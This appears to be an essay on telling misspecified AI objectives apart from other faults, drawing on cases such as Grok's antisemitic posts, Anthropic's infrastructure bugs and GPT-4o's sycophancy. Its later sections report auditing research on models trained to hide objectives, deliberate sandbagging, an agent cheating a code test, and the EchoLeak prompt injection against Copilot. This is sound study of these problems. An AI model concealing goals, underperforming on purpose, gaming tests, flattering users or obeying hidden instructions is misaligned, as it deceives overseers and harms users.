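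More training data, more inputs or a larger model are the usual remedies for lack of capability. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that they can backfire when the label is wrong. Suppose two patients have similar claims histories, but one lives an hour from the nearest clinic. She is likely to be slightly sicker, but also to cost less because she misses appointments. Telling the algorithm where she lives improves its prediction of her costs and moves her down the list. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a general rule that developers should leave out an input if, given the other inputs, its correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs.

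Their result suggests a way to tell a weak system from a wrong objective. Engineers can make the system more capable and track both its score on the written objective and the outcome people want. If both improve, ability was the limit. If the score rises while the outcome gets worse, the objective is probably at fault. When a system seems to fail at the written objective itself, as with the seizure answer, that already suggests a lack of ability.

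The sepsis model sold by Epic, a large US supplier of medical-records software, shows how hard this can be in practice. The model was meant to warn staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the results of a later evaluation across 38,455 hospital stays. The area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that the model would give a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

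Those rates imply that about 66 in every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would detect 22 of them, miss 44, and raise about 159 false alarms. Clinicians had trouble noticing this because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

The figures show that the model worked badly, but not why. Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, blames the records. Staff entered laboratory results and vital signs late, or in fields the model couldn't read, so a clinician relying on the same records would have had the same trouble. Raji and colleagues classify the case as poor testing and note that the model was badly calibrated for other hospitals. Poor testing better explains why hospitals bought the model than why it missed sepsis.

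Investigators could test Santoro's explanation by filling in the missing values for past patients and running the unchanged model again. If it then caught most cases, he would be right. If it still missed them, investigators could compare its predictions with the label its developers had used. Poor performance on that label would suggest that the model lacked capability, while good performance on the label but not on sepsis would suggest that the label was a poor stand-in for the disease, the same fault as in the health algorithm. Even if Santoro is right about the records, a warning system that depends on timely entries may be unsuitable for a busy hospital, where late entries are normal.

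Santoro's clearer case of bad input is the missile strike that killed 165 people, most of them young girls, at a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. A preliminary US military investigation found that a targeting database still listed the school as a military site, a listing that had been wrong for at least ten years. Some commentators questioned how much weight AI should have in such decisions. Santoro replies that a person consulting the database would have reached the same conclusion.

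A useful test for faulty or outdated input is to give a competent person the same information and see whether they make the same mistake. The test can understate the system's own fault, though, because a careful analyst might have noticed how old the entry was and asked for a recent photograph, and designers can require a system to do the same. A more direct test is to correct the record and run the system again. The remedy is to correct the record and improve the procedure for keeping it current, since a retrained system would read the same false entry.

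Bad data can also enter earlier, during training, and correcting the input then doesn't fix the error. In 2011 Idaho set out to calculate limits on assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities, using a formula fitted to past records. After recipients sued over sudden cuts, a court ordered the state to disclose the formula. According to the civil-liberties lawyer Richard Eppink, whom Raji and colleagues quote, the state had thrown out two-thirds of its records because of entry errors and data that made no sense. A recipient whose file was accurate could still have received the wrong limit. To correct the limits, the state would have had to refit the formula on sound data.

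### Instructions and machinery

Strictly speaking, a bad instruction at deployment is a kind of misspecification, but it is worth separating from a wrong training target because removing it doesn't require retraining the model.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI attributed this to an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, which the company said had made Grok deviate from its intended behaviour. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that an outdated instruction had got back into the system prompt and led the bot to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The update was live for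 16 hours. xAI said the underlying language model was not the cause. The company removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

Others suspected a different instruction. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed out that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek thought Grok's training had probably contributed too.

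Engineers could choose between these explanations by giving the same model the same posts with and without each instruction. If the abuse stopped without the outdated line, removing that line would be an effective repair. The training could still be partly at fault, because a differently trained model might have received the same instruction and declined to copy a Nazi's tone. Putting xAI's prompt into other models would help test this. xAI had an obvious interest in blaming the prompt, which was quick to change, rather than the model, which was its main product. Its explanation could still be true, but that interest is a reason to test the prompt in other models too.

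An infrastructure bug is a fault in the software or hardware that runs the model. The model and its instructions may be fine. Users began complaining in August 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs behind the complaints.

One bug sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up questions tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. Another bug put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

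The remaining bug was in the step that chooses each word. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and separate software then picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic found these with a fast, approximate method that sometimes dropped the most likely word on certain chips. A workaround for a related fault had hidden this problem since December 2024 without the engineers knowing. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause.

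All this made the model seem to have become careless. Some users might reasonably have suspected Anthropic of cutting quality to save computing power, which would have been a change of objective. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The word-choice bug could also appear or vanish depending on whether engineers had debugging tools on.

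To identify such a fault, engineers can run the same model on the same input using different hardware. Anthropic's engineers reproduced the word-choice bug in a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on the specialised chips. They corrected the routing, withdrew the faulty changes and switched to an exact method for finding the most likely words, all without changing what Claude had learned.

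### When the owner wanted the harmful target

Whether the health algorithm was given the wrong objective depends on what its owners wanted. In *Science*, Obermeyer and colleagues judged it by its stated goal of predicting complex health needs, and by that standard cost was the wrong label. Nine months earlier, in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), Obermeyer and Mullainathan wrote that hospitals and insurers focus on costs, and that from their private point of view the algorithm was optimising the right thing. They still saw the objective function as the root cause, but they attributed the choice of cost to a conflict between what health-care businesses want and what society wants.

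If the owners wanted to find expensive patients, the written objective matched the intended one and was not misspecified, but Ruth would still have lost her place to Carl.

Calling something an error requires a standard, which may be the owner's purpose, the needs of the people affected, the law, or the welfare of society as a whole. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) separates two of these by giving the policymaker a measure of social welfare and the algorithm's designer a private objective. This seems right to me as a way of classifying errors, and it affects the repair, because a designer who chose a bad proxy by mistake, rather than to serve a private objective, will usually welcome a better one.

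Someone whose AI system does exactly what they wanted has no reason to change it, so the remedy has to come from customers, contracts or regulation.

One weakness of judging misspecification by the owner's purpose is that owners can revise their account of that purpose after a scandal. A company that wanted to keep people on their screens can say it had hoped to make them happy and chose a poor proxy. Evidence from before the harm is more reliable, such as what the company told its buyers, which results it tracked, and what it paid staff bonuses for. The health algorithm's manufacturer did at least check the findings and work on a new label, though the upcoming publication in *Science* gave it other reasons to cooperate.

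Even an owner who cared only about money might have been using the wrong label. Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes do not reduce costs overall but mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, so the savings come from avoidable costs. The algorithm trained on avoidable costs found 21.5% of them, compared with 18.7% for the one trained on total costs, and its top group was 21.0% Black instead of 14.1%. It is worth checking whether the target serves the owner before deciding that the owner's interests conflict with everyone else's.

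Where the conflict is real, "harmful objective" is a better description than "misspecified objective", because an engineer looking for a mismatch between the owner's purpose and the code won't find one. The harm is no smaller than if the objective had been misspecified, and the people responsible may deserve more blame.

### Is every error a wrong objective?

One could argue that all these faults are wrong objectives, because training produces whatever its target and data favour, so any bad behaviour shows that the target failed to rule it out. CoinRun partly supports this argument. The reward formula was correct, but using it on levels with the coin in varied places would have produced a better agent. Anyone who counts the choice of levels as part of the objective can fairly call CoinRun a misspecification. The boundary between the two faults is partly a matter of definition, and the label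 matters less than knowing to change the levels rather than the formula.

The argument explains Anthropic's bugs much less well. Claude assigned a high probability to the right word, but faulty software discarded it, and no training target could have prevented that. Saying that Anthropic's engineers had the wrong objective because they chose the approximate method for its speed would stretch the claim too far. By the same reasoning, the clerk who failed to update the Minab entry had the wrong objective too. If any choice by anybody counts, no possible error could show the claim to be false, and an engineer couldn't use it to decide whether to change a label, a database or a server.

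Raji and colleagues challenge the assumption on other grounds. They argue that worrying about misspecified objectives presumes the industry can get AI systems to carry out any clearly stated objective. They sorted 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and false claims about what products could do. They count choosing the wrong target variable as one of many engineering failures. They selected cases in which the technology failed, so the collection can't show what share of AI harm comes from wrong objectives. AI systems have also become far more capable since then, which probably makes wrong objectives relatively more important, because a more capable system will also pursue a bad target more effectively. But capable systems can still fail because of false records or faulty servers.

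The opposite mistake, overlooking a wrong objective, is also possible. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) classifies failures by whether they arise in a technical component, in an agent's cycle of checking and acting, in how the agent handles the limits people have set, or in a network of agents and its governance. This scheme helps find where a system departed from its intended function, but only if someone has stated that function correctly. The health algorithm, for example, would count as working correctly if its specification were "predict next year's medical costs".

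Pan and colleagues also point out that one serious incident can involve several levels at once. An investigator who finds one fault therefore has reason to look for others. Grok's case had at least two parts, a software update and the old instruction it brought back. Deleting the instruction stops the abuse, and checking updates before release makes it less likely that another old instruction will return.

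The order of the tests matters mainly because some take much less time and money than others. Running a request on another server, removing a line from a prompt or correcting a record is usually quick. Retraining a model with a different label or new situations can be slow and expensive, so it makes sense to rule out the simpler faults first.

| Fault | What is wrong | Documented case | Test that helps separate it | Repair |
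|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective misspecification | The written objective differs from what the responsible people want | Health algorithm that predicted costs | Score the harmful and the wanted result with the written objective; the harmful one does as well or better. Change only the label and compare | Change the label, reward or weights, then retrain |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The system learned a different target that also fitted its training | CoinRun | The written objective scores the behaviour badly, yet the system skilfully pursues something else when the two targets come apart | Add training situations that separate the targets |
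| Lack of capability | The system cannot do the task well enough | Search answer about seizures; possibly the Epic sepsis model | It does badly on the written objective even with sound inputs, and a stronger system with the same target does better | Improve the system, narrow its use or withdraw it |
| Faulty or outdated input | The system receives false or missing information | Minab targeting record; Santoro's explanation of the Epic model | Correct the input and run the unchanged system again | Correct the record and the way people maintain it |
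| Bad instruction at deployment | A prompt or setting asks for the wrong behaviour | Grok, on xAI's account | Keep the model and the request the same, and remove the instruction | Edit the instruction and check future changes |
| Infrastructure bug | Software or hardware does not run the model properly | Claude, August and September 2025 | Run the same model and input on different machinery | Withdraw the faulty change or fix the code |

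## What behaviour, incident reports and logs reveal

Many of the tests that separate a wrong objective from other faults require access that only the developer has. An outsider cannot retrain a company's model on a different label or move a request to another of its servers. A journalist, a regulator or a user who lost his savings usually has to start with what the system did, press reports of similar cases and perhaps a log of the conversation. With a good log, an investigator can often find a bad instruction, a false record or a broken tool, but it is much harder to establish that the system learned a wrong objective in training.

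### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring, from a system's behaviour, the reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and pointed out that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

For example, suppose an outsider doesn't know *w* in the video service's score of minutes + *w* × rating, and sees the service recommend video A (30 minutes, rating 2) over video B (12 minutes, rating 5). If the formula has this shape and the service always picks the higher score, *w* must be below 6. Every value from 0 up to 6 fits, and seeing the same choice a thousand more times would not narrow the range, but seeing a choice between two different videos could. If the service then recommends video D (14 minutes, rating 5) over video C (20 minutes,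 rating 3), *w* must also be above 3, so it lies between 3 and 6.

Amin and Singh (2016) proved a general result along these lines in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Observing an agent in each environment rules out some rewards, and an experimenter who can design the environments freely needs only a small number of them. In the video example, each well-chosen pair halves the range, so ten more pairs would shrink it from 3 to about 0.003. Some ambiguity remains after every experiment, but most of it is harmless. Doubling all the scores, or adding ten to each, never changes a recommendation. A reward of zero for everything also cannot be ruled out, since it makes every behaviour optimal.

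The result assumes that the agent behaves optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They had in mind machines that learn what people want by watching them, and people make systematic mistakes, but the mathematics applies to any agent of unknown competence. They split an agent into a reward *R* and a *planner* *p*, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. The behaviour is then *p*(*R*). For every planner there is an opposite one, −*p*, which does with any reward what *p* would do with the negative of that reward:

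(−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*)

Giving the opposite planner the opposite reward makes the two minus signs cancel:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*)

Two agents with opposite objectives can behave identically in every situation, including ones nobody has tried yet. One recommender might pick the video with the highest score, while another multiplies every score by −1 and picks the lowest. Viewers could not tell them apart without reading the code. From the outside, a system that skilfully keeps people watching looks the same as one that aims to drive them away and fails every time.

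Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simpler explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't help identify what the agent wants. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the agent's goal and the way it pursues that goal adds only two minus signs to the program, so the explanation is barely more complex. Some absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one, such as an agent that wants nothing and has a planner that produces this behaviour regardless. The argument needs a reasonable programming language, since one could contrive a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to assume something about what the agent wants or how competent it is, and cannot get this assumption from the observations alone.

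An investigator usually has good grounds for assuming that a deployed AI system is broadly competent at pursuing its objective, because developers train these systems to score well and test them on thousands of tasks. The investigator can dismiss the possibility, for example, that a winning chess program was trying to lose. A smaller and more familiar difficulty remains, because a bad answer may come from pursuing the wrong objective competently or the right one poorly.

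Even when a system is known to be competent, two rewards that fit training equally well can favour different behaviour in new conditions, as in CoinRun. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) suggests that developers keep all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour and use them to bound the probability of harmful actions. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. Its method computes a probability for each plausible reward, narrows the range as evidence comes in, and then checks the result by training a model on the inferred reward.

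### Two explanations of the flattering assistant

Suppose an investigator has only the chat window and complaints about the assistant that praised the business plan. She has two hypotheses. The *approval* hypothesis is that the assistant tells users whatever they seem to want to hear. The *optimism* hypothesis is that it praises any plan, whoever wrote it and whatever the user thinks of it.

In every complaint, the user had shown the assistant his own plan and hoped for praise. Both hypotheses predict praise in that situation, say 95% of the time, so reading a thousand such conversations would not change the odds between them.

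She needs a conversation in which the hypotheses predict different answers. So she attaches one of the plans the assistant had praised and writes that her brother-in-law wants her to invest in it, that she thinks it is foolish and that she hopes the assistant agrees. She expects criticism about 90% of the time if the approval hypothesis is right, and praise about 90% of the time if the optimism hypothesis is right. She tries five wordings and gets criticism four times and praise once.

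| Hypothesis | Probability of these five answers |
|---|---|
| Approval | 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.06561 |
| Optimism | 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00009 |

The answers are 729 times more probable under approval than under optimism. Even if she first thought optimism was ten times more likely, she should now think approval is about 73 times more likely.

Those numbers depend on her guess of 90%, and five wordings of one request are not really independent, so the true odds are less lopsided. More seriously, she left out the hypothesis that the assistant may be unable to follow a cash-flow forecast and so falls back on the user's opinion. That also predicts criticism of the brother-in-law's plan. To check, she can submit the plan without hinting at her own view and ask for its three biggest weaknesses. If the assistant names the real ones, it already had the ability in the earlier tests. This supplies the assumption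 about competence that Armstrong and Mindermann say observers need, at least if the assistant is trying to answer the question.

She now has a fairly good description of the learned objective, but she doesn't know where it came from. The raters may have rewarded agreement, or the company may have told the assistant to take the user's side. She can sometimes test the second possibility by sending the same requests through the developer's programming interface, which may not include the chat service's system prompt. If the flattery continues there, the prompt is probably not the whole explanation. She can't learn much about the raters by chatting with the assistant.

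### Public incident reports

Press coverage is the other evidence that anyone can consult. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm from AI systems. Pittaras and McGregor tried to establish technical causes from these reports in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022). Expert annotators tagged 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, with the system's goal, the methods behind it and the technical causes of the failure. They marked each tag "known" if they were nearly certain and "potential" if they thought it likely.

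Pittaras and McGregor report that the goals were nearly always known, the methods could be known in many cases, and the exact causes were seldom known to outsiders. Incidents were tagged with an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 technical causes. Just over half of all tags were marked "potential" rather than known. If every goal tag was known, only about 39% of the method and cause tags were. The nearly four causes tagged per incident, many of them uncertain, are therefore possible causes rather than a diagnosis.

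To draw up the list, an annotator looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal. The annotator then uses the methods and failures recorded for those incidents, together with expert knowledge, to infer what probably happened in the new case. This is a reasonable way to begin, but it makes unusual causes easy to miss, and a wrong guess about one incident can influence the tags on the next. Pittaras and McGregor ask annotators to link each tag to a passage in the reports and explain their reasoning, so that others can at least catch such mistakes.

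The "goal" here is a task such as translation or face recognition, which is much less specific than a written objective. For the health algorithm, the goal would be something like identifying patients who need extra care. A newspaper report might well have left out the cost label, which explained the harm.

The categories for causes can also be too broad to guide a repair. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups, an incident listed in the database under "distributional bias". With more information, an investigator might have found that the instructions to human raters had skewed their feedback, a problem that could be fixed by rewriting the instructions. The paper also cites two crashes of the same autonomous vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. Both could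 easily be filed as collisions with the same technical cause, though engineers would have to fix different things.

### Looking for behaviour that someone planted

Published incidents rarely have a confirmed cause, so they can't show how often investigators get the diagnosis right. To measure that, researchers plant an unwanted behaviour in a model and ask others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise, known as an *auditing game*. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward and then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The teams' methods included searching the training data, which outside investigators can rarely do.

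In another game from the same year, Jordan Taylor and colleagues studied *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Investigators who saw only inputs and outputs could not reliably identify the sandbagging models. Testing competence by asking questions, as the investigator did with the business plan, can therefore mislead, because a model that hides an ability will seem to lack it.

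People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator that can start afresh each time. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are easy to see. Others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain conversations. Some copies learned the behaviour from example chats, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had displayed it. The researchers then trained each copy, by one of two methods, not to admit the behaviour. Every combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment method was used, which gave 56 models.

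The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then listed ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard because a company can't rebuild its product to act on each one. But Haiku was a small model even in 2025, so a stronger investigator might do considerably better.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a helper model write a large variety of inputs, ran the target on all of them and returned every result. When the investigator had to write inputs for the same technique itself, it did no better than with chat, and in two thirds of those attempts it never used the technique. Much of the benefit therefore came from trying many different inputs.

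Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly for models with the stronger concealment training. One tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. Models often confessed to faults they didn't have when it was used, and the investigator wasted effort on false leads.

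The investigator's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from example chats and had the stronger concealment training. For that hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

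It is hard to say which figure is closer to a real case. Commercial assistants learn much from example conversations, which suggests the lower figure, but no ordinary company trains its assistant to hide that it flatters people. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerged gradually from many sources.

The results for the flattering assistant are somewhat encouraging. The investigator reliably found open flattery through chat alone, but it found deference to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64 attempts. With summaries of longer automated test conversations, it found this deference in 41 of 64. The same summaries reduced its success with a different behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, from 60 to 37, because it relied on them and explored less. The investigator could also misread good evidence. One model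 became increasingly peppy during a conversation, and the investigator called this sycophancy even though the summaries described it directly.

An investigator can identify a behaviour in AuditBench without finding its source. "It flatters users" is the correct answer for all four flattering models, although two learned to flatter from documents and two from chats. An investigator with a perfect score still wouldn't know which training file to remove.

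Occasionally a tool also reveals something about the source of a behaviour. One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. When a tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked there, much like the users in its training chats. This led the investigator to the behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts. More often, tracing a behaviour to the examples that caused it requires training-data attribution, and therefore access to the data.

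### What an agent's log has to contain

Investigators have a better chance of tracing an error when the system is an *AI agent*, which carries out a task in steps using tools such as a browser or an email account, because each step can leave a record. Ezell and colleagues worked out which records an investigator needs, starting from three kinds of cause. *System factors* are choices in building the agent, including its training data, feedback, learning methods and system prompt. *Contextual factors* are the task, the tools and the information the agent meets. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act. They use this term without claiming that agents think as people do. They usually treat a misspecified reward as a system factor, but accept that communicating the task more clearly may sometimes be the better remedy.

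Ezell and colleagues' main case is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. In 2025 researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that Copilot's filters had missed both the malicious instructions and the outgoing data. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden command for a request from the user, or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. This matters for the repair because marking the source of each piece of text more clearly might solve the first problem but not the second.

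| Record | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| System prompt and user's messages | Run the request again without a suspect instruction |
| Web pages, emails and tool results the agent received | Look for false information or hidden commands |
| Logs of the software around the model, such as filters | See whether it removed, altered or failed to block something |
| The model's written reasoning | See what it took the task to be and where its plan changed |
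| Exact model version, settings and random seed | Reproduce the incident |
| Tool versions, permissions, errors and state before and after | Separate a broken or over-powerful tool from a bad decision |
| Change log, including training data, feedback and learning methods | See what the developer altered before the behaviour appeared |

A model's written reasoning sometimes openly states a bad plan. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that wrote out a strategy for cheating on a test of its code before carrying it out. But the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. It can also become less informative if developers penalise models for writing about cheating, since the models may then keep cheating without mentioning it.

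Most of these records concern a single incident. Only the change log contains much information about how developers set the objective in training, and it stays with the developer unless an investigator is entitled to ask for it. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep change logs for every version and share them with investigators on request. For the most serious incidents, they also want investigators to have secure access to the model.

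Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies store complete activity logs for a limited period by default and extend it if an investigation begins. Companies could store logs for longer from the start where harm is more likely or would be more severe, as with an agent that helps users make financial decisions, which would cover the case of the man with the business plan. Storing logs reduces users' privacy. Some approved customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. They would let fewer customers have such agreements, and would include redacted logs in the incident reports that some laws now require.

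### Finding the step that went wrong

Even a complete log can be very hard to read. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the agent and the step at fault in 184 logs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own judgements. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion, and the labelled logs became a benchmark called Who&When.

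Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models, mainly GPT-4o. Showing the model the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent at fault, with an accuracy of 53.5%, against about 21% for random guessing. Going through the log one step at a time worked best for finding the exact step, with an accuracy of 14.2%, against about 12% for guessing. On the longest logs, with roughly 90 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero. An engineer may not need the exact step, though, and allowing an error of five steps either way raised the best result to 43.1% in one set of logs.

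Researchers have since built better methods for finding the point of failure. One has a model write down rules that a correct run should obey and then checks each step against them. Another hides the parts of a coding log that are irrelevant to the failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reviews this work and still describes the best models' accuracy at this task as modest. It notes that in a run of 50 to 200 steps, a bad decision at step 7 may not show until step 50, after many other decisions have built on it.

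*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) tests a system from Amazon on 60 artificial logs in which a user had become dissatisfied. The system found the step where the error began in 72.7% of cases (95% interval 59% to 85%) and ranked the right step among its top three in 85%. These logs had at most 16 steps and one planted fault each, so the 72.7% isn't comparable with the 14.2% from Who&When.

The findings on repair may be more useful than those on diagnosis. After the diagnosis, a second part of TRACE opens the relevant files to check the suspected cause. The check is needed because a user's correction looks the same whether the company's documents are out of date or lack the information altogether. For faults in the documents, reading the files raised the system's accuracy in choosing between updating an entry and writing a new one from 33% to 83%. Overall, TRACE recommended the right kind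 of change to the right file in 82% of cases, more often than it had identified the right step, so some recommended repairs were correct even though the initial diagnosis was wrong.

### What counts as the cause

All these accuracy figures depend on what the researchers accepted as the right answer. In Who&When, an error counts as decisive if the failed task would have succeeded with that error corrected and everything after it done correctly. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts as the cause.

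Suppose three agents assess the business plan together. One copies last year's rents at step 3, another leaves out tax at step 8, and the third calls the plan brilliant at step 12. If the rents had been right and the later work sound, the team would have advised against the plan, so step 3 is the cause by this definition. That helps whoever maintains the rent data. An engineer who wants the assistant to stop flattering people would need to look at step 12, where the third agent gave praise that even the faulty figures may not have justified.

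Choosing the earliest error is a convention for picking one condition out of several, much like those Collingwood, Hart and Honoré described, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge using it. The definition also favours early errors, because it assumes that correcting the early error removes all the later ones. In a real run, the agent at step 8 might have left out the tax even if the earlier error had been corrected. The human experts judged what would have happened, and nobody reran the system with the step corrected.

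Who&When always attributes a failure to an agent and a step, so it cannot attribute one to the training that made all the agents sycophantic. TRACE always locates the fault in the material around the model: a prompt, a tool description, a file of procedures, or the company's documents and the search that retrieves them. This suits a system meant to repair such material without retraining, but if the model's learned objective were at fault, TRACE would have no category for it and might recommend editing a document that was fine.

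*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) also has no category for a wrong objective among its 12 categories of root cause. It examined 385 faults from 40 public code projects for building and running agents. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in other software that the agent relied on (21.9%). These percentages come from a table that counts 361 causes.

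Shah and colleagues drew their sample from bug reports and merged code changes, which were unlikely to include faults from a wrongly set training objective. Most developers of agent software use a language model that another company trained, and they can't correct its training by editing their own code. The sample therefore doesn't show that wrong objectives are rare. Most of the 145 practitioners they surveyed said the study's categories covered the faults they had met, though some suggested adding failures of meaning and of coordination between agents.

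The study is better evidence that ordinary software faults can look like a wrongly set objective. In 24 cases the visible symptom was odd behaviour, such as an agent that repeated steps or ignored its assigned role. In 12 of those cases, the root cause was software that mishandled the record of what the agent had done so far. Someone who saw only the behaviour might have blamed the model's training.

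A single log is therefore weak evidence of a wrong objective, but a large collection can be much stronger. Zhang and colleagues found that their methods were unreliable on individual failures, but when they added up the results for one of their systems, every method correctly identified the agent most often at fault. The same approach could help explain flattery. If an assistant praises bad plans under different system prompts, with accurate documents, working tools and several versions of the surrounding software, none of those is likely to be the main cause. The most likely source is then the model's training, and the investigator has good reason to ask the developer what changed in training before the praise began.

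## From odd behaviour to reward signal to repair

An AI developer can examine the reward signals, the training examples and a record of what changed, while an investigator with only a chat window cannot. OpenAI has twice described using this evidence to trace an odd habit back to training. The first case was an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, flatter people. A year later, the company explained why its newer models kept mentioning goblins. In both cases, some of the repair came before the explanation.

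### The flattering update

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the company could call this an error by a standard that predated the update.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

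An invented example makes this less mysterious. Suppose two signals score every answer from 0 to 1, and feedback has a weight of *w* while the primary signal has the remaining 1 − *w*. An honest answer about a business plan scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on feedback. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. Their totals are:

honest = 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

flattering = 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

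The flattering answer scores higher once *w* passes 0.375. At 0.3 the honest answer leads by 0.68 to 0.62, and at 0.45 the flattering one leads by the same margin. The fault lies in the weighting, so an engineer who inspected each signal separately would find nothing broken. The primary signal scores the honest answer higher, and the feedback signal correctly records what people clicked.

Suppose the engineers start with only the primary signal and consider adding two more, feedback with a weight of 0.3 and a signal for up-to-date information with a weight of 0.25. Both answers are equally up to date. If the engineers add either signal alone, the honest answer still scores higher. If they add both, the primary signal's weight drops to 0.45, and the flattering answer scores 0.495 on the primary and feedback signals combined, while the honest answer scores 0.48. Testing each addition separately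 would not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal it either. The standard evaluations covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy.

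The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model. They seemed to like it. But OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in these tests, so it was partly judging the model by the same signal that had helped train it. The cost-predicting health algorithm passed its accuracy checks for much the same reason.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and good quantitative results. It released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

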